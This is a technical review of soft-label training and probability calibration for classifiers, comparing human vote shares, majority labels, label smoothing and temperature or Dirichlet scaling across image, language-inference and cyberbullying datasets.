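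Soft labels raised average accuracy from 83.5 to 84.5 per cent on CIFAR-10 and from 49.4 to 51.4 per cent on ImageNet-Far. Every network improved on every test set. Cross-entropy against the correct labels improved more, falling from 0.7 to 0.5 on CIFAR-10 and from 2.9 to 1.8 on ImageNet-Far. The soft-label networks were much less confident when they were wrong and only slightly less confident when they were right.

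In a second experiment, the team fine-tuned networks already trained on the 50,000 photographs, using CIFAR-10H images with several kinds of target. One alternative to human votes was mixup, which blends two images and their labels in the same proportions, so a picture might be 70 per cent cat and 30 per cent truck. The table gives the cross-entropy on held-out images for two of the networks (lower is better).

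| Fine-tuning target | DenseNet, human votes | DenseNet, original labels | PyramidNet, human votes | PyramidNet, original labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 0.61 | 0.15 | 0.54 | 0.12 |
| Original labels | 0.59 | 0.14 | 0.51 | 0.11 |
| Mixup | 0.36 | 0.13 | 0.49 | 0.11 |
| Average votes for the category | 0.39 | 0.18 | 0.36 | 0.14 |
| Votes for the image | 0.32 | 0.17 | 0.28 | 0.13 |

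Training on the votes for each image gave the best match to people's labels. It also slightly raised the loss against the original labels, because a network that spreads its probability where people's votes are split gives less to the correct answer. On CIFAR-10.1, a separate set of similar photographs, this increase disappeared. DenseNet's loss there was 0.40 with soft labels and 0.51 with the original labels. Peterson and colleagues found that using human labels did not reduce accuracy.

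They describe mixup as less effective than any method based on human votes, but it beat one such method, category averages, on DenseNet and on one version of ResNet (0.40 against 0.44). Mixup, which needs no votes, therefore achieved much of the gain in fidelity on some networks, but very little on PyramidNet.

More accurate networks did not necessarily match people's votes more closely. Before fine-tuning, Shake-Shake was the state of the art among the eight networks, but it was not one of the three that matched the votes best. Averaging the predictions of all eight gave a cross-entropy of 0.41 against the votes, which was better than any of the eight alone but worse than the soft-label networks in the table.

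Peterson and colleagues also claim that soft labels protect against adversarial attacks, which are small changes to an image designed to cause mistakes. Their simpler attack shifts every pixel slightly in the direction that raises the loss. Average accuracy after this attack was 24.5 per cent for the soft-label networks and 20.8 per cent for those fine-tuned on original labels, but only five of the eight networks improved. Soft labels halved the average loss, from about 5.7 to 2.8, which corresponds to raising the typical probability of the correct label from 0.4 to 6 per cent. When the researchers repeated the step many times, accuracy fell to 1 per cent with soft labels and to zero without them. Soft labels made the networks less confident in their wrong answers but did not stop the attack. The two-point gain on ImageNet-Far is better evidence of robustness.

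### Fewer votes and less reliable annotators

CIFAR-10H has many votes per image and accurate annotators. In *A Case for Soft Loss Functions*, Uma, Fornaciari and colleagues (2020) tried soft labels on two datasets without those advantages. These were the part-of-speech data from Twitter, with about five votes per word, and LabelMe, a set of photographs of scenes such as streets and forests, with about 2.5 votes per image. Annotators were right less than 70 per cent of the time on both, compared with 95 per cent on CIFAR-10H.

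The comparison also included Deep Learning from Crowds, which trains the classifier while estimating and correcting for each annotator's biases. In the table, accuracy means agreement with the dataset's reference label, and cross-entropy measures how far the classifier's predictions are from the annotators' votes.

| Training target | Accuracy: words | LabelMe | CIFAR-10H | Cross-entropy: words | LabelMe | CIFAR-10H |
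|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference label | 89.2 | 97.2 | 65.2 | 3.34 | 4.86 | 2.61 |
| Majority label | 77.9 | 80.4 | 65.7 | 2.58 | 3.07 | 2.63 |
| Deep Learning from Crowds | 76.5 | 83.5 | 68.3 | 2.16 | 2.80 | 3.51 |
| Soft label | 80.0 | 84.9 | 66.6 | 1.67 | 1.64 | 1.11 |

On all three tasks, soft-label training had the lowest cross-entropy and the highest entropy correlation (0.67, 0.39 and 0.22) of any method, including majority-label training.

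Networks trained on reference labels were far more accurate on the two datasets with unreliable annotators. For 11 per cent of the items in those datasets, nobody had chosen the correct label, so no weighting of the votes could recover it. These networks' predictions also differed most from the votes, partly because they were correct where annotators had made mistakes. On such data, a model that matched the votes perfectly would reproduce the annotators' errors, so a developer who wants correct answers should pay for better labels first.

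The CIFAR-10H results come from a poorly trained network. It reached about 66 per cent accuracy after training on 7,000 images, whereas Peterson and colleagues' soft-label networks, trained on 9,000 images, averaged 84.5 per cent on other CIFAR-10 photographs. The fall in cross-entropy from 2.63 to 1.11 is therefore probably larger than it would be for a well-trained network.

Uma and colleagues also compared two ways of making soft labels. Applying softmax to the vote counts gave higher accuracy than using plain vote shares on the part-of-speech data (80.0 against 79.0) and on LabelMe (84.9 against 83.5), but plain shares did better on CIFAR-10H (66.6 against 65.5).

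The number of votes explains the reversal. If a LabelMe image has two votes for one category and one for another, their vote shares are 0.67 and 0.33. Applying softmax to the vote counts gives them 0.46 and 0.17 instead, and spreads the remaining 0.37 over the six categories that nobody chose. This helps when the correct label may have no votes. With fifty votes, softmax concentrates the probability on the most popular label. For one CIFAR-10H image, 33 people chose "dog", 13 "deer" and 4 "horse", and softmax gives "dog" practically all the probability. The target is then almost a majority label, so the accuracy of 65.5 per cent is close to the 65.7 per cent for majority labels.

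### Relabelling as a confound

The reference label for that image is "deer". A network trained on the original labels learns "deer", while one trained on the votes learns mostly "dog". If the second network does better, the reason could be its soft target or the different top label. Peterson and colleagues compared soft labels only with the original labels, so their accuracy gains mix the two effects.

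A fair test needs a third network trained on the majority label of the new votes. Comparing it with the network trained on the original labels gives the effect of relabelling, and comparing it with the network trained on soft labels gives the effect of softness. By a rough calculation from Uma and colleagues' results for CIFAR-10H, relabelling added 0.5 points of accuracy and softness added 1.0, but results from repeated runs also varied by about a point.

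Pavlovic, Paun and Poesio (2026), in *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration*, ran this test on handwritten digits from MNIST and artificial ones from Ambiguous-MNIST. A generator produces the artificial images by mixing the internal codes of two digits, and their labels come from the probabilities of an existing digit classifier. They chose about 3,000 images from MNIST and 2,500 from Ambiguous-MNIST to include easy, ambiguous and hard cases, so disagreement is more common in the sample than in MNIST as a whole.

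Each of 480 people judged about 70 images, giving an average of six annotations per image. For every digit from 0 to 9, they answered "yes", "no" or "unsure". In the main version of the soft label, "yes" counts as 1 and "unsure" as 0.5, and each person's scores for an image are scaled to sum to 1. Someone who says yes to "1" and unsure to "7" therefore contributes two thirds to "1" and one third to "7". The image's soft label is the average of its annotators' contributions.

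Re-annotation changed the top label for about 3 per cent of the MNIST images and 33 per cent of the artificial ones. Annotators disagreed on 40 per cent of the MNIST images and 81 per cent of the artificial ones. Pavlovic and colleagues then trained three small networks on each kind of target and scored them separately on unanimous and disputed images. These are the results for LeNet, the best of the three, scored against the new human labels.

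| Training target | Accuracy, unanimous | Accuracy, disputed | KL, unanimous | KL, disputed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST: original label | 93.9 | 73.9 | 0.178 | 2.21 |
| MNIST: new majority label | 93.5 | 73.7 | 0.175 | 1.66 |
| MNIST: soft label | 95.2 | 76.6 | 0.181 | 0.67 |
| Ambiguous-MNIST: machine label | 77.7 | 56.3 | 0.529 | 1.61 |
| Ambiguous-MNIST: new majority label | 92.5 | 60.7 | 0.266 | 0.91 |
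| Ambiguous-MNIST: soft label | 96.5 | 65.1 | 0.262 | 0.48 |

On MNIST, relabelling had almost no effect on LeNet's accuracy, while training on soft labels instead of majority labels added 1.6 points on unanimous images and 2.9 on disputed ones. The test set has only about 180 disputed images, so 2.9 points is roughly five images. Across the three networks, this gain on disputed images ranged from 0.9 to 4.9 points and was statistically significant for the two stronger networks.

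On the unanimous artificial images, most of the accuracy gain came from relabelling, which added 9.0 to 14.8 points depending on the network. Making the labels soft added 4.0 to 7.1. On disputed images, relabelling added only 0.7 to 4.4 points, while making the labels soft added 4.4 to 6.3. Without training on the new majority labels as a comparison, all of these gains would have seemed to come from soft labels.

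Relabelling also affects test scores. On disputed MNIST images, LeNet trained on soft labels scored 73.7 per cent against the original labels and 76.6 per cent against the new ones, a gain as large as that from changing the training target.

The gain in fidelity was larger and came almost entirely from disputed images. LeNet's KL divergence on disputed MNIST images fell from 1.66 with new majority labels to 0.67 with soft labels, but barely changed on unanimous ones. An average over an easy dataset can therefore hide most of the benefit of soft labels.

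The share of the fidelity gain that comes from relabelling depends on the measure. On disputed MNIST images, relabelling accounts for about a third of the total fall in KL divergence but only a tenth of the fall in the Brier score, which drops from 0.290 to 0.281 with relabelling and then to 0.189 with soft labels. The difference may be due to a few images on which the network gave almost no probability to the annotators' answer.

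On disputed images, training with soft labels also made the probability that a network gave to the top label vary less from one run to another. Pavlovic and colleagues saw the same pattern on CIFAR-S, a set of photographs whose annotators gave probabilities for their most likely answers. They did not report accuracy or KL divergence for that set.

### Softness without human votes

The original labels of Ambiguous-MNIST were already soft, since they came from a classifier's probabilities, but they matched human judgments badly. LeNet trained on these labels matched their top answer on 88 per cent of disputed images, but matched the human majority on only 56 per cent. Training on hard human majority labels brought its predictions much closer to the human label distribution on the same images, with a KL divergence of 0.91 rather than 1.61.

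Pavlovic and colleagues also checked whether networks were less confident on images that more annotators were unsure about. For the network with two hidden layers, the correlation between its confidence and the share of unsure annotators was −0.72 when trained on human soft labels, −0.38 on human majority labels and −0.10 on machine labels. They limit their conclusion about machine labels to the one method that generated them, and a better generator might come closer to human labels.

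Label smoothing is a cheaper way to soften a target. It takes a fixed amount of probability, α, from the majority label and spreads it evenly over all the labels, including the majority label. With three labels and α = 0.3, every target becomes 0.8 for the majority label and 0.1 for each of the others, regardless of how the votes were split. Kohli compared label smoothing at five strengths against soft labels on ChaosNLI.

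| Training target | KL divergence | Entropy correlation | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority label | 0.226 | 0.487 | 76.9 |
| Smoothed, α = 0.2 | 0.175 | 0.483 | 76.4 |
| Smoothed, α = 0.5 | 0.201 | 0.446 | 77.5 |
| Soft label | 0.136 | 0.643 | 77.8 |

The best smoothing achieved more than half of the reduction in KL divergence without any extra votes. Adjusting a model's probabilities after training may also recover part of the gain. But no amount of smoothing improved the entropy correlation by more than 0.002, because it softens every item's label equally and so can't show which items people disagree about.

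Smoothing also involves a trade-off between clear and contested items. On the third of items with the most disagreement, smoothing with α = 0.5 had a lower KL divergence than soft labels (0.143 against 0.167). On the third with the least disagreement, its KL divergence was more than twice that of soft labels (0.265 against 0.121). Kohli checked whether the soft-label model had merely fitted one group's votes by training it on 80 of the annotators and testing it against the other 20, and the conclusions held.

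### Is the vote split the correct target?

Singh and colleagues argue that the vote split is the correct target because a classifier already outputs a distribution. They attribute benefits such as less overfitting to using the correct target, not to making the target softer.

They tested soft labels on ChaosNLI, on POPQUORN (3,700 texts, each rated for politeness by about seven people) and on 1,103 CIFAR-10H images chosen to cover all levels of disagreement. A large pretrained network converted each text or image into a fixed list of numbers, and they trained only a small classifier on these lists. The soft and majority labels came from the same votes, so relabelling can't explain the differences. The table shows averages over ten runs.

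| Dataset | Accuracy, majority label | Accuracy, soft label | KL, majority label | KL, soft label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChaosNLI | 51.8 | 55.3 | 0.367 | 0.319 |
| POPQUORN | 52.0 | 52.0 | 0.430 | 0.361 |
| CIFAR-10H, contested images | 78.5 | 78.1 | 0.596 | 0.406 |

In Singh and colleagues' experiments, soft-label training improved fidelity to the human label distribution on all three datasets, but improved accuracy on only one. KL divergence fell by 32 per cent on CIFAR-10H, 13 per cent on ChaosNLI and 16 per cent on POPQUORN, an average of 20 per cent. The paper gives the average as 32 per cent, which is the figure for CIFAR-10H alone. Entropy correlation rose on every dataset and more than doubled on ChaosNLI, from 0.130 to 0.284.

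These experiments don't test the explanation, because they include no soft targets built without each item's votes. Kohli's results partly support it, because some of the gain in KL divergence comes from softness alone. But the information about which items are contested comes from the votes.

Singh and colleagues also say that soft labels improve robustness, by which they mean that training can run longer before validation loss starts to rise. They did not test the classifiers on unfamiliar data or under attack.

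### When the soft labels are wrong

Soft labels also contain errors, especially if they come from a few votes or one person's stated confidence. *Learning with Confidence* (de Vries and Thierens, 2025) studied the effect of such errors in tabular data, meaning rows of measurements such as age and blood values.

They first simulated two overlapping groups of points and estimated the centre of each. Hard labels gave each point's true group, and soft labels gave the exact probability that it belonged to each. Soft labels led to better estimates at every sample size, especially for small samples. They then added random errors with a standard deviation of 0.1 to the soft labels and left the hard labels clean. With these errors, the hard labels led to better estimates for samples larger than about 50 points.

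That threshold doesn't apply to vote shares. The simulation set a probability to zero whenever an error would have pushed it below zero, so probabilities near zero came out too high on average, a bias that more data can't remove. The vote share from five randomly drawn annotators has a larger random error, about 0.22 when the true share is 0.6, but it is right on average. The simulation's hard labels were also always correct, whereas majority labels can be wrong.

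For a more realistic test, de Vries and Thierens used 17 public datasets. They trained a model on each one, treated its answers as the truth, and then hid some of the columns. Each row's soft label was the distribution of the model's answers when the hidden columns were filled with plausible values. They then trained four simple kinds of classifier, such as logistic regression and decision trees, both singly and in ensembles that average several classifiers. With accurate soft labels, the best soft-label ensemble beat the best hard-label ensemble for three of the four kinds and did not differ significantly for the fourth.

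They next distorted the labels in ways that psychologists have observed in people. An overconfident annotator's estimate, for example, was

p̂ = p + β sin(πp)

where p is the true probability and β the strength of the distortion. At the highest strength, β = 0.3, a true probability of 0.6 becomes 0.89. The other distortions made estimates too low, too extreme or too close to one half. Soft-label ensembles remained the best at ranking cases by their true class under all four.

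Random errors did more damage, and they provide the clearest evidence against soft labels in these experiments. When the true labels were fairly certain, hard-label ensembles were as accurate as soft-label ones, or slightly more accurate at high noise levels. They also came closer to the true probabilities overall, even when the true labels were uncertain. This is probably because keeping only the top label discards any error too small to change it.

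The last test used 717 urine samples. Medical experts had judged whether each patient had an infection and rated their confidence from 5 to 10, so "no infection" with a confidence of 8 became the soft label (0.8, 0.2). The best soft-label and hard-label methods predicted the diagnosis equally well, but most soft-label methods came much closer to the experts' confidence. The experts had discussed every case rated 6 or below until they agreed, so the data contain few contested cases. Matching one expert's confidence also doesn't show that a model can predict how several experts would split.

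### Which models benefit

The gain in fidelity from soft labels over majority labels is well established across a wide range of model sizes, provided that the votes are reasonably reliable. The networks that Pavlovic and colleagues trained on digits have fewer than 250,000 weights. Kohli's have 86 million and 355 million, and the advantage of soft labels over smoothing in entropy correlation was larger for the bigger model (0.249 against 0.154). In the comparison of 14 training methods, soft labels improved nearly all the probability-based scores on models of up to 8 billion parameters.

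Accuracy gains are smaller and less dependable, and they may shrink as models improve. On ChaosNLI, soft labels added 3.6 points to Singh and colleagues' small classifier but only 0.9 points to Kohli's 86-million-parameter model, which had already learned the task from other data. The 0.9-point gain was not statistically significant.

That earlier training also helped the model match the distribution of human labels. Even with majority labels, Kohli's model had a lower KL divergence (0.226) than Singh and colleagues' classifier had with soft labels (0.319), although the test items differed. A developer with a weak model may get closer to human judgment by replacing the model than by collecting more votes. Soft labels still helped Kohli's model, lowering its KL divergence to 0.136.

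Robustness to unfamiliar data is the gain with the least support. The evidence comes mainly from Peterson and colleagues' 2019 image networks, which they compared only with networks trained on the original labels. Repeating the ImageNet-Far test with networks trained on the majority labels of the new votes would show how much of the two-point gain comes from relabelling.

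## Adjusting a trained model's probabilities to human votes

Recalibration adjusts a classifier's predictions without changing the network, whereas retraining on soft labels takes computing time and access to the training data. A developer fits a small formula on some labelled items, then passes every prediction through it. The simplest formula has one adjustable number.

### Temperature scaling

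Temperature scaling divides a model's raw scores z by a temperature T before applying softmax:

Q_T = softmax(z / T)

A temperature above 1 flattens the prediction, and one below 1 sharpens it. For the cyberbullying comment, raw scores of 3.81, 1.39 and 0 produce the overconfident prediction (0.90, 0.08, 0.02). Dividing them by a temperature of 3 gives 1.27, 0.46 and 0, which changes the prediction to (0.58, 0.26, 0.16). The votes split (0.6, 0.2, 0.2), so the KL divergence falls from 0.40 to 0.01 and the Brier score from 0.137 to 0.005. No other temperature gives a noticeably lower KL divergence on this comment.

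A developer who has a model's probabilities but not its logits can raise each probability to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, and divide the results by their sum. *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (Mattei and Loureiro, 2026) shows that this gives the same result as dividing the logits by T before the softmax, and proves that raising T never lowers a prediction's entropy.

*On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) made the method popular. The method cut the expected calibration error of a 110-layer network from 16.5 to 1.3 per cent on photographs in 100 categories.

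### Fitting to majority labels or to votes

Developers usually choose the temperature that gives the lowest cross-entropy on held-out items with one label each. If that label is the majority label, lowering the temperature always reduces the cross-entropy on items the model gets right. Mattei and Loureiro prove that if the model's top label is right on every held-out item, the best temperature is zero, which means complete certainty. Only mistakes raise the best temperature, so a temperature fitted to majority labels depends on how often the model gets the majority label wrong, not on how much people disagree.

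Suppose a model gives "yes" a probability of 0.95 on a large group of items, and 70 per cent of people would say yes to each. The best temperature depends on the target:

| Fitting target | Share of targets that are "yes" | Best temperature |
|---|---|---|
| Individual votes | 0.70 | 3.5 |
| Majority of 5 votes | 0.84 | 1.8 |
| Majority of 25 votes | 0.98 | 0.7 |

In each case the adjusted probability equals the share in the middle column. With 25 votes per item, fitting to the majority makes an overconfident model even more confident.

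Tao, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth*, found a similar difference on CIFAR-10H. The best temperature for one network was 2.03 with majority labels and 3.18 with vote shares. They also built an artificial dataset in which annotators split 70–30 on one of three clusters of points. Fitting to majority labels there gave a temperature of 0.62 and widened the gap between the model's confidence and the votes from 6.3 to 9.6 percentage points.

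### The Dirichlet map

Temperature scaling can't reorder labels. Annotators chose "moderate" and "severe" equally often for the cyberbullying comment, but every temperature leaves "moderate" ahead. Dirichlet calibration, which Kull, Kängsepp and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Beyond temperature scaling*, can correct this:

Q′ = softmax(W log Q + b)

For K labels, W is a K-by-K table of weights and b is a list of K offsets, so three labels need 12 numbers. The name comes from the assumption that the model's predictions for items of each true label follow a Dirichlet distribution. Under that assumption, the formula follows from Bayes' rule.

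Dividing the log-probabilities in the example by 2.2 and adding 0.63 to the result for "severe" gives exactly (0.6, 0.2, 0.2). But the map applies the same adjustment to every comment, so it helps only if the model generally underrates "severe". For a comment with the prediction (0.10, 0.48, 0.42), it would also change the top label from "moderate" to "severe". Mattei and Loureiro prove that temperature scaling is the only map linear in the raw scores or log-probabilities that never changes the top label.

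The number of parameters in a full map grows quickly with the number of labels, reaching 10,100 for 100 labels. When Guo and colleagues fitted a map of this size to the raw scores of their 110-layer network, the network's calibration error rose from 16.5 to 25.5 per cent.

Neither method can separate two items to which the model assigns the same probabilities. Suppose the model predicts (0.90, 0.08, 0.02) both for the disputed comment and for one that everybody calls "mild". The single prediction with the best average Brier score is the mean of their vote shares, (0.8, 0.1, 0.1). It lowers the Brier score on the disputed comment from 0.137 to 0.060 but raises it on the unanimous one from 0.017 to 0.060. The average improves, but the predictions still don't show which comment people dispute.

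### Early results on language inference

In their 2021 work on ChaosNLI, Zhang and colleagues raised the temperature until the average entropy of the predictions matched that of the votes. The resulting temperature was 1.75 for items from SNLI and 2 for items from MNLI, a similar collection with more varied text. They also fine-tuned the model on 1,000 other ChaosNLI items with ten votes each, and removed 10,000 single-label items from its earlier training data to keep the number of annotations the same.

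| | KL, SNLI items | KL, MNLI items | Accuracy, SNLI items | Accuracy, MNLI items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.548 | 0.799 | 71.0 | 60.4 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.281 | 0.324 | 71.0 | 60.4 |
| Fine-tuning on ten votes per item | 0.203 | 0.179 | 74.0 | 69.0 |

The KL divergence fell by roughly half, which was about three quarters of the reduction from fine-tuning. Some of the accuracy gain may come from training on the same kind of contested items that appear in the test.

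Matching the average entropy of the human votes did not minimize the divergence. Zhang and colleagues used a related method that moves a fixed amount of probability away from the top label, and found that flattening the predictions beyond the human entropy reduced the divergence further. Flattening also left the model unsure about every item, whereas fine-tuning produced a spread of entropies much like that of the votes.

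### Five steps on cyberbullying comments

Bisharat and colleagues measured how much each kind of adjustment adds on their 9,553 Instagram comments. Their starting model takes a comment and the five before it as input, then predicts whether the comment is worse than mild and, if so, whether it is severe. They trained one version on majority labels and an otherwise identical version on vote shares. They put all comments on the same post in the same one of ten test folds, so no model was tested on a post it had trained on.

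Their Brier score is the sum-of-squares version, taken over the three severity levels. Votes for "not cyberbullying" don't count, which leaves some comments with only three or four votes.

| Model and adjustment | Brier score | Total variation distance |
|---|---|---|
| Majority-label training, no adjustment | 0.294 | 0.318 |
| Temperature fitted to majority labels | 0.182 | 0.263 |
| 12-number map fitted to majority labels | 0.164 | 0.237 |
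| 12-number map fitted to vote shares | 0.144 | 0.233 |
| Soft-label training and the vote-fitted map | 0.137 | 0.228 |
| Estimated sampling-noise floor | 0.069 | – |

Temperature scaling closes half the gap between the starting score and the floor without using the vote shares. The vote-fitted map closes 67 per cent of the gap, and soft-label training closes 70 per cent. The floor is probably too low, because the team divided 1 − Σ S(k)² by five votes, while an unbiased estimate divides by four, or by less for comments with fewer votes. A corrected floor would be at least 0.086, which would raise all the percentages but not change their order.

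Accuracy would not have shown these differences. The five strongest of 11 systems all had a macro F1 between 0.68 and 0.70. Before adjustment, the two versions of the main model had similar F1 scores of 0.685 and 0.696, but Brier scores of 0.294 and 0.155.

The team also fitted a single temperature to the vote shares, which separates the effect of the target from that of the more flexible map:

| Brier score | Fitted to majority labels | Fitted to vote shares |
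|---|---|---|
| One temperature | 0.182 | 0.161 |
| 12-number map | 0.164 | 0.144 |

Changing the target and using the larger map each lower the score by about 0.02. Bisharat and colleagues attribute most of the benefit of vote shares to the map's flexibility, but that benefit is measured against the majority-fitted map, which already has the same flexibility.

Much of the improvement comes from matching the average vote shares. A lookup table that used only the model's top-ranked label, returning the average vote shares for that label, had a Brier score of 0.154. This was better than both temperature adjustments. Replacing the map with a small network of about a thousand parameters gave a score of 0.143, so a more flexible adjustment offered little further improvement. The map even worked on Qwen3.6-27B, a language model that had received the annotators' instructions but no training on their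 labels, lowering its score from 0.342 to 0.149.

### What soft-label training still adds

Two controls softened the majority label without using the vote proportions. Label smoothing moved a tenth of the probability from that label to the others. SORD gave more probability to severity levels closer to the majority label, so a comment labeled "mild" had the target (0.67, 0.24, 0.09).

| Training target | Brier score before the map | After the vote-fitted map |
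|---|---|---|
| Majority label | 0.294 | 0.144 |
| Label smoothing | 0.271 | 0.143 |
| SORD | 0.167 | 0.143 |
| Vote shares | 0.155 | 0.137 |

Before adjustment, SORD achieved about nine tenths of the improvement that came from training on vote shares. After adjustment, all the models trained without vote shares performed equally well, and soft-label training remained slightly better. A simpler network that chose among the three levels directly, also trained on vote shares, scored 0.136, so the advantage doesn't depend on the two-step design.

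Soft-label training has an advantage of only 0.007 over majority-label training, but the advantage appears to be real. It held in all five repetitions with different random starting points. The team also hid one vote per comment from both training and adjustment, and the soft-label model predicted the hidden vote better in all ten folds. On the 487 comments whose majority label was "severe", however, the adjusted majority-label model scored better by about 0.006. A platform that mainly wants to catch threats therefore has little reason to retrain.

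### Unanimous comments and single votes

The models scored worst on unanimous comments, with Brier scores of 0.32 to 0.34, and best on three-two splits, at 0.06 to 0.07. Unanimous comments are rare in this dataset, so both soft-label training and the map favor predictions that fit divided comments. Grouping comments by their observed votes also exaggerates the contrast. If 80 per cent of people would call a comment "mild" and the rest "moderate", five annotators will all choose "mild" about a third of the time. A model that correctly predicts the 80–20 split looks underconfident on those votes and gets a Brier score of 0.08.

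One vote per comment is enough to fit the map. The adjusted model's Brier score was 0.146 with one vote each, the same as with all five in that comparison. As in training on sampled votes, the errors average out, and thousands of comments are plenty to estimate 12 numbers. Bisharat and colleagues conclude that a platform can use the single labels it already has. That works if the labels come from a varied pool of annotators, but if one trained reviewer supplied them all, the map would reproduce that reviewer's habits.

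### Results on irony and abusive conversations

The team repeated the steps on EPIC, where annotators judged whether a text was ironic, and on ConvAbuse, which has five levels of abuse. The table shows what percentage of the gap to each dataset's floor the model had closed after each step.

| Dataset | Temperature, majority labels | Vote-fitted map | Soft-label training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instagram comments | 50 | 67 | 70 |
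| EPIC | 63 | 63 | 67 |
| ConvAbuse | 27 | 22 | 32 |

Temperature scaling provided most of the improvement on EPIC and ConvAbuse, and soft-label training again added a little. Despite its earlier success, the vote-fitted map did no better than temperature scaling on EPIC and did worse on ConvAbuse, where five labels require fitting 30 parameters and the map may have overfitted. About two thirds of the gap on ConvAbuse remained after all the steps, so calibration is not always enough, even though it is recommended over retraining.

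### Does fitting to majority labels fail?

Tao and colleagues argue that calibration to majority labels fails structurally when annotators disagree. They adjusted two networks on each of four datasets. To measure expected calibration error (ECE), they drew one label per item from its votes, computed the error against those labels, and averaged over 100 draws. Unlike ordinary ECE, this measure doesn't penalise a model for matching the votes. The table shows this error in per cent and the cross-entropy against vote shares for one network on each of two datasets.

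| Adjustment | CIFAR-10H, error | CIFAR-10H, cross-entropy | ChaosNLI, error | ChaosNLI, cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.97 | 0.692 | 27.79 | 1.384 |
| Temperature, majority labels | 4.29 | 0.363 | 10.55 | 0.886 |
| Dirichlet map, majority labels | 4.46 | 0.395 | 11.55 | 0.889 |
| Temperature, vote shares | 1.51 | 0.293 | 3.22 | 0.862 |
| Temperature, one vote per item | 1.45 | 0.296 | 2.82 | 0.862 |
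| Dirichlet map, vote shares | 1.25 | 0.271 | 2.57 | 0.839 |
| Isotonic regression, vote shares | 0.72 | 0.340 | 2.65 | 0.934 |

Calibration error depends far more on the target, majority labels or votes, than on the map used to adjust the probabilities. The target appears to matter less for cross-entropy, where a temperature fitted to majority labels achieves 91 per cent of the best method's reduction on ChaosNLI and 78 per cent on CIFAR-10H. This largely reconciles the paper's findings with the results on Instagram comments. Fitting to majority labels corrects the worst overconfidence, and fitting to votes corrects much of what remains.

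Isotonic regression shows why calibration error alone is a poor guide. It replaces the model's confidence in its top label with the vote share usually found at that confidence level. It has the lowest calibration error in the table on CIFAR-10H, but it doesn't learn how to divide the remaining probability among the other labels. On ChaosNLI, its cross-entropy is worse than that of ordinary temperature scaling fitted to majority labels.

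The paper defines its Brier scores as squared distances from the vote shares, but the values it reports for this network on ChaosNLI, 0.51 to 0.65, don't fit that definition. A squared distance can't exceed the KL divergence, which is only about 0.2 for the best method (its cross-entropy minus the entropy of the votes). The scores were probably computed against single sampled votes, which would raise every method's score by the same amount and leave the ranking unchanged.

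One vote per item was again enough, giving a calibration error within 0.6 percentage points of the result with full vote shares for all eight combinations of dataset and network. On CIFAR-10H, about 250 images were enough to fit the temperature.

For developers with only majority labels, Tao and colleagues propose smoothing them by the model's average uncertainty. If the model gives the majority label an average probability of 0.8, the method spreads 0.2 evenly over all the labels and fits the temperature to that target. This cut the calibration error to 1.57 per cent on CIFAR-10H and 4.16 per cent on ChaosNLI. The method relies on the model's average uncertainty being close to the annotators' disagreement, which is not guaranteed. For one network on skin photographs, it produced a temperature of 3.98, whereas fitting to the votes gives 2.68, and the error fell only from 17.0 to 15.5 per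 cent.

The team also tried giving each item its own temperature, calculated from features such as the gap between the model's top two probabilities. This brought no overall improvement, but they fitted the temperatures only to majority labels. Fitting them to votes would be a fairer test of whether item-specific temperatures help.

Two of the four datasets consist of skin photographs with artificial votes. The team generated the votes from a table of how often dermatologists confuse one diagnosis with another, so every photograph with the same diagnosis had the same expected split of votes. Results on these datasets therefore can't show whether an adjusted model can identify the individual photographs doctors would disagree on.

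### Finding the comments people dispute

A moderator might want a model to flag comments that people disagree on. On a yes-or-no task, temperature scaling can't improve the flagging, because it moves every probability towards or away from one half without changing which comments are closest to it. With three or more labels, temperature scaling can somewhat change how the comments rank by uncertainty.

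On the Instagram comments, the entropy of the soft-label model's predictions correlated at only 0.12 with the entropy of the votes, and the vote-fitted map raised this to 0.14. Bisharat and colleagues call a comment contested if no severity level received at least four of the five votes. When a contested comment was paired with a clear one, the model was more uncertain about the contested one 54 per cent of the time, barely better than chance. Five votes measure disagreement noisily, which lowers any correlation. Kohli's soft-label model reached 0.64 on ChaosNLI, which has a hundred votes per item, so the poor result may not apply to other tasks.

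The team also simulated sending the 30 per cent of comments with the lowest model confidence to human moderators. The model's predictions matched the majority label on 77.0 per cent of the rest. Choosing comments by the actual entropy of their votes gave 75.0 per cent, and combining the two criteria gave 77.2 per cent, so knowing where people disagreed hardly helped. When half the comments went to moderators, the combination gave 82.8 per cent, compared with 79.7 per cent for confidence alone. Part of that gain comes from removing divided comments, whose majority labels are the least reliable.

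This test measures whether routing prevents errors against the majority label. A platform might instead want people to judge every contested comment, and the model's confidence is nearly useless for that. Bisharat and colleagues recommend routing by confidence and showing moderators the predicted distribution, though they haven't tested how this affects moderators' decisions. The weak correlation is a reason for caution, because moderators may take a flat prediction to mean that a comment is divisive when it is weak evidence about that particular comment.

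### Abstaining when the model and the crowd differ

In *CROWD-CALIBRATOR*, Khurana, Nalisnick and colleagues (2024) use a second model to estimate how people would vote. The main classifier, trained on majority labels, abstains unless its prediction is close enough to that estimate.

The best versions usually add the entropy of the classifier's prediction to the distance, because distance alone would let the classifier answer whenever it and the crowd are equally unsure. If the estimated split is (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) and the classifier predicts (0.90, 0.08, 0.02), the total variation distance is 0.30 and the entropy is 0.37, for a total of 0.67. A classifier that predicts the split exactly has a distance of zero but an entropy of 0.95, so its total is higher and it is more likely to abstain.

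For language inference, Khurana and colleagues trained the second model on ChaosNLI's vote shares. On 312 test items, their method let the classifier answer 36 per cent at 90 per cent accuracy, compared with 8 per cent when the classifier abstained whenever its own top probability was low. The area under the curve of accuracy against the share of items answered was 0.858, up from 0.811 for that baseline.

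The reason for the gain is unclear from this comparison because the second model had learned from ChaosNLI's human votes, while the classifier had been trained only on ordinary data. Fine-tuning the classifier on the same votes, then abstaining when its confidence is low, would show whether the distance between the two models adds anything beyond what the votes provide.

No hate-speech dataset had enough votes per text for this approach, so the team trained a small model for each of 24 annotators who had labelled more than 2,000 texts, and combined the models' predictions. On the main test set, the best version had an area of 0.929, compared with 0.930 for ordinary confidence. Temperature scaling practically didn't change the latter figure, as expected on a yes-or-no task. The confidence of a model trained on soft labels from a few votes did worse, at 0.918.

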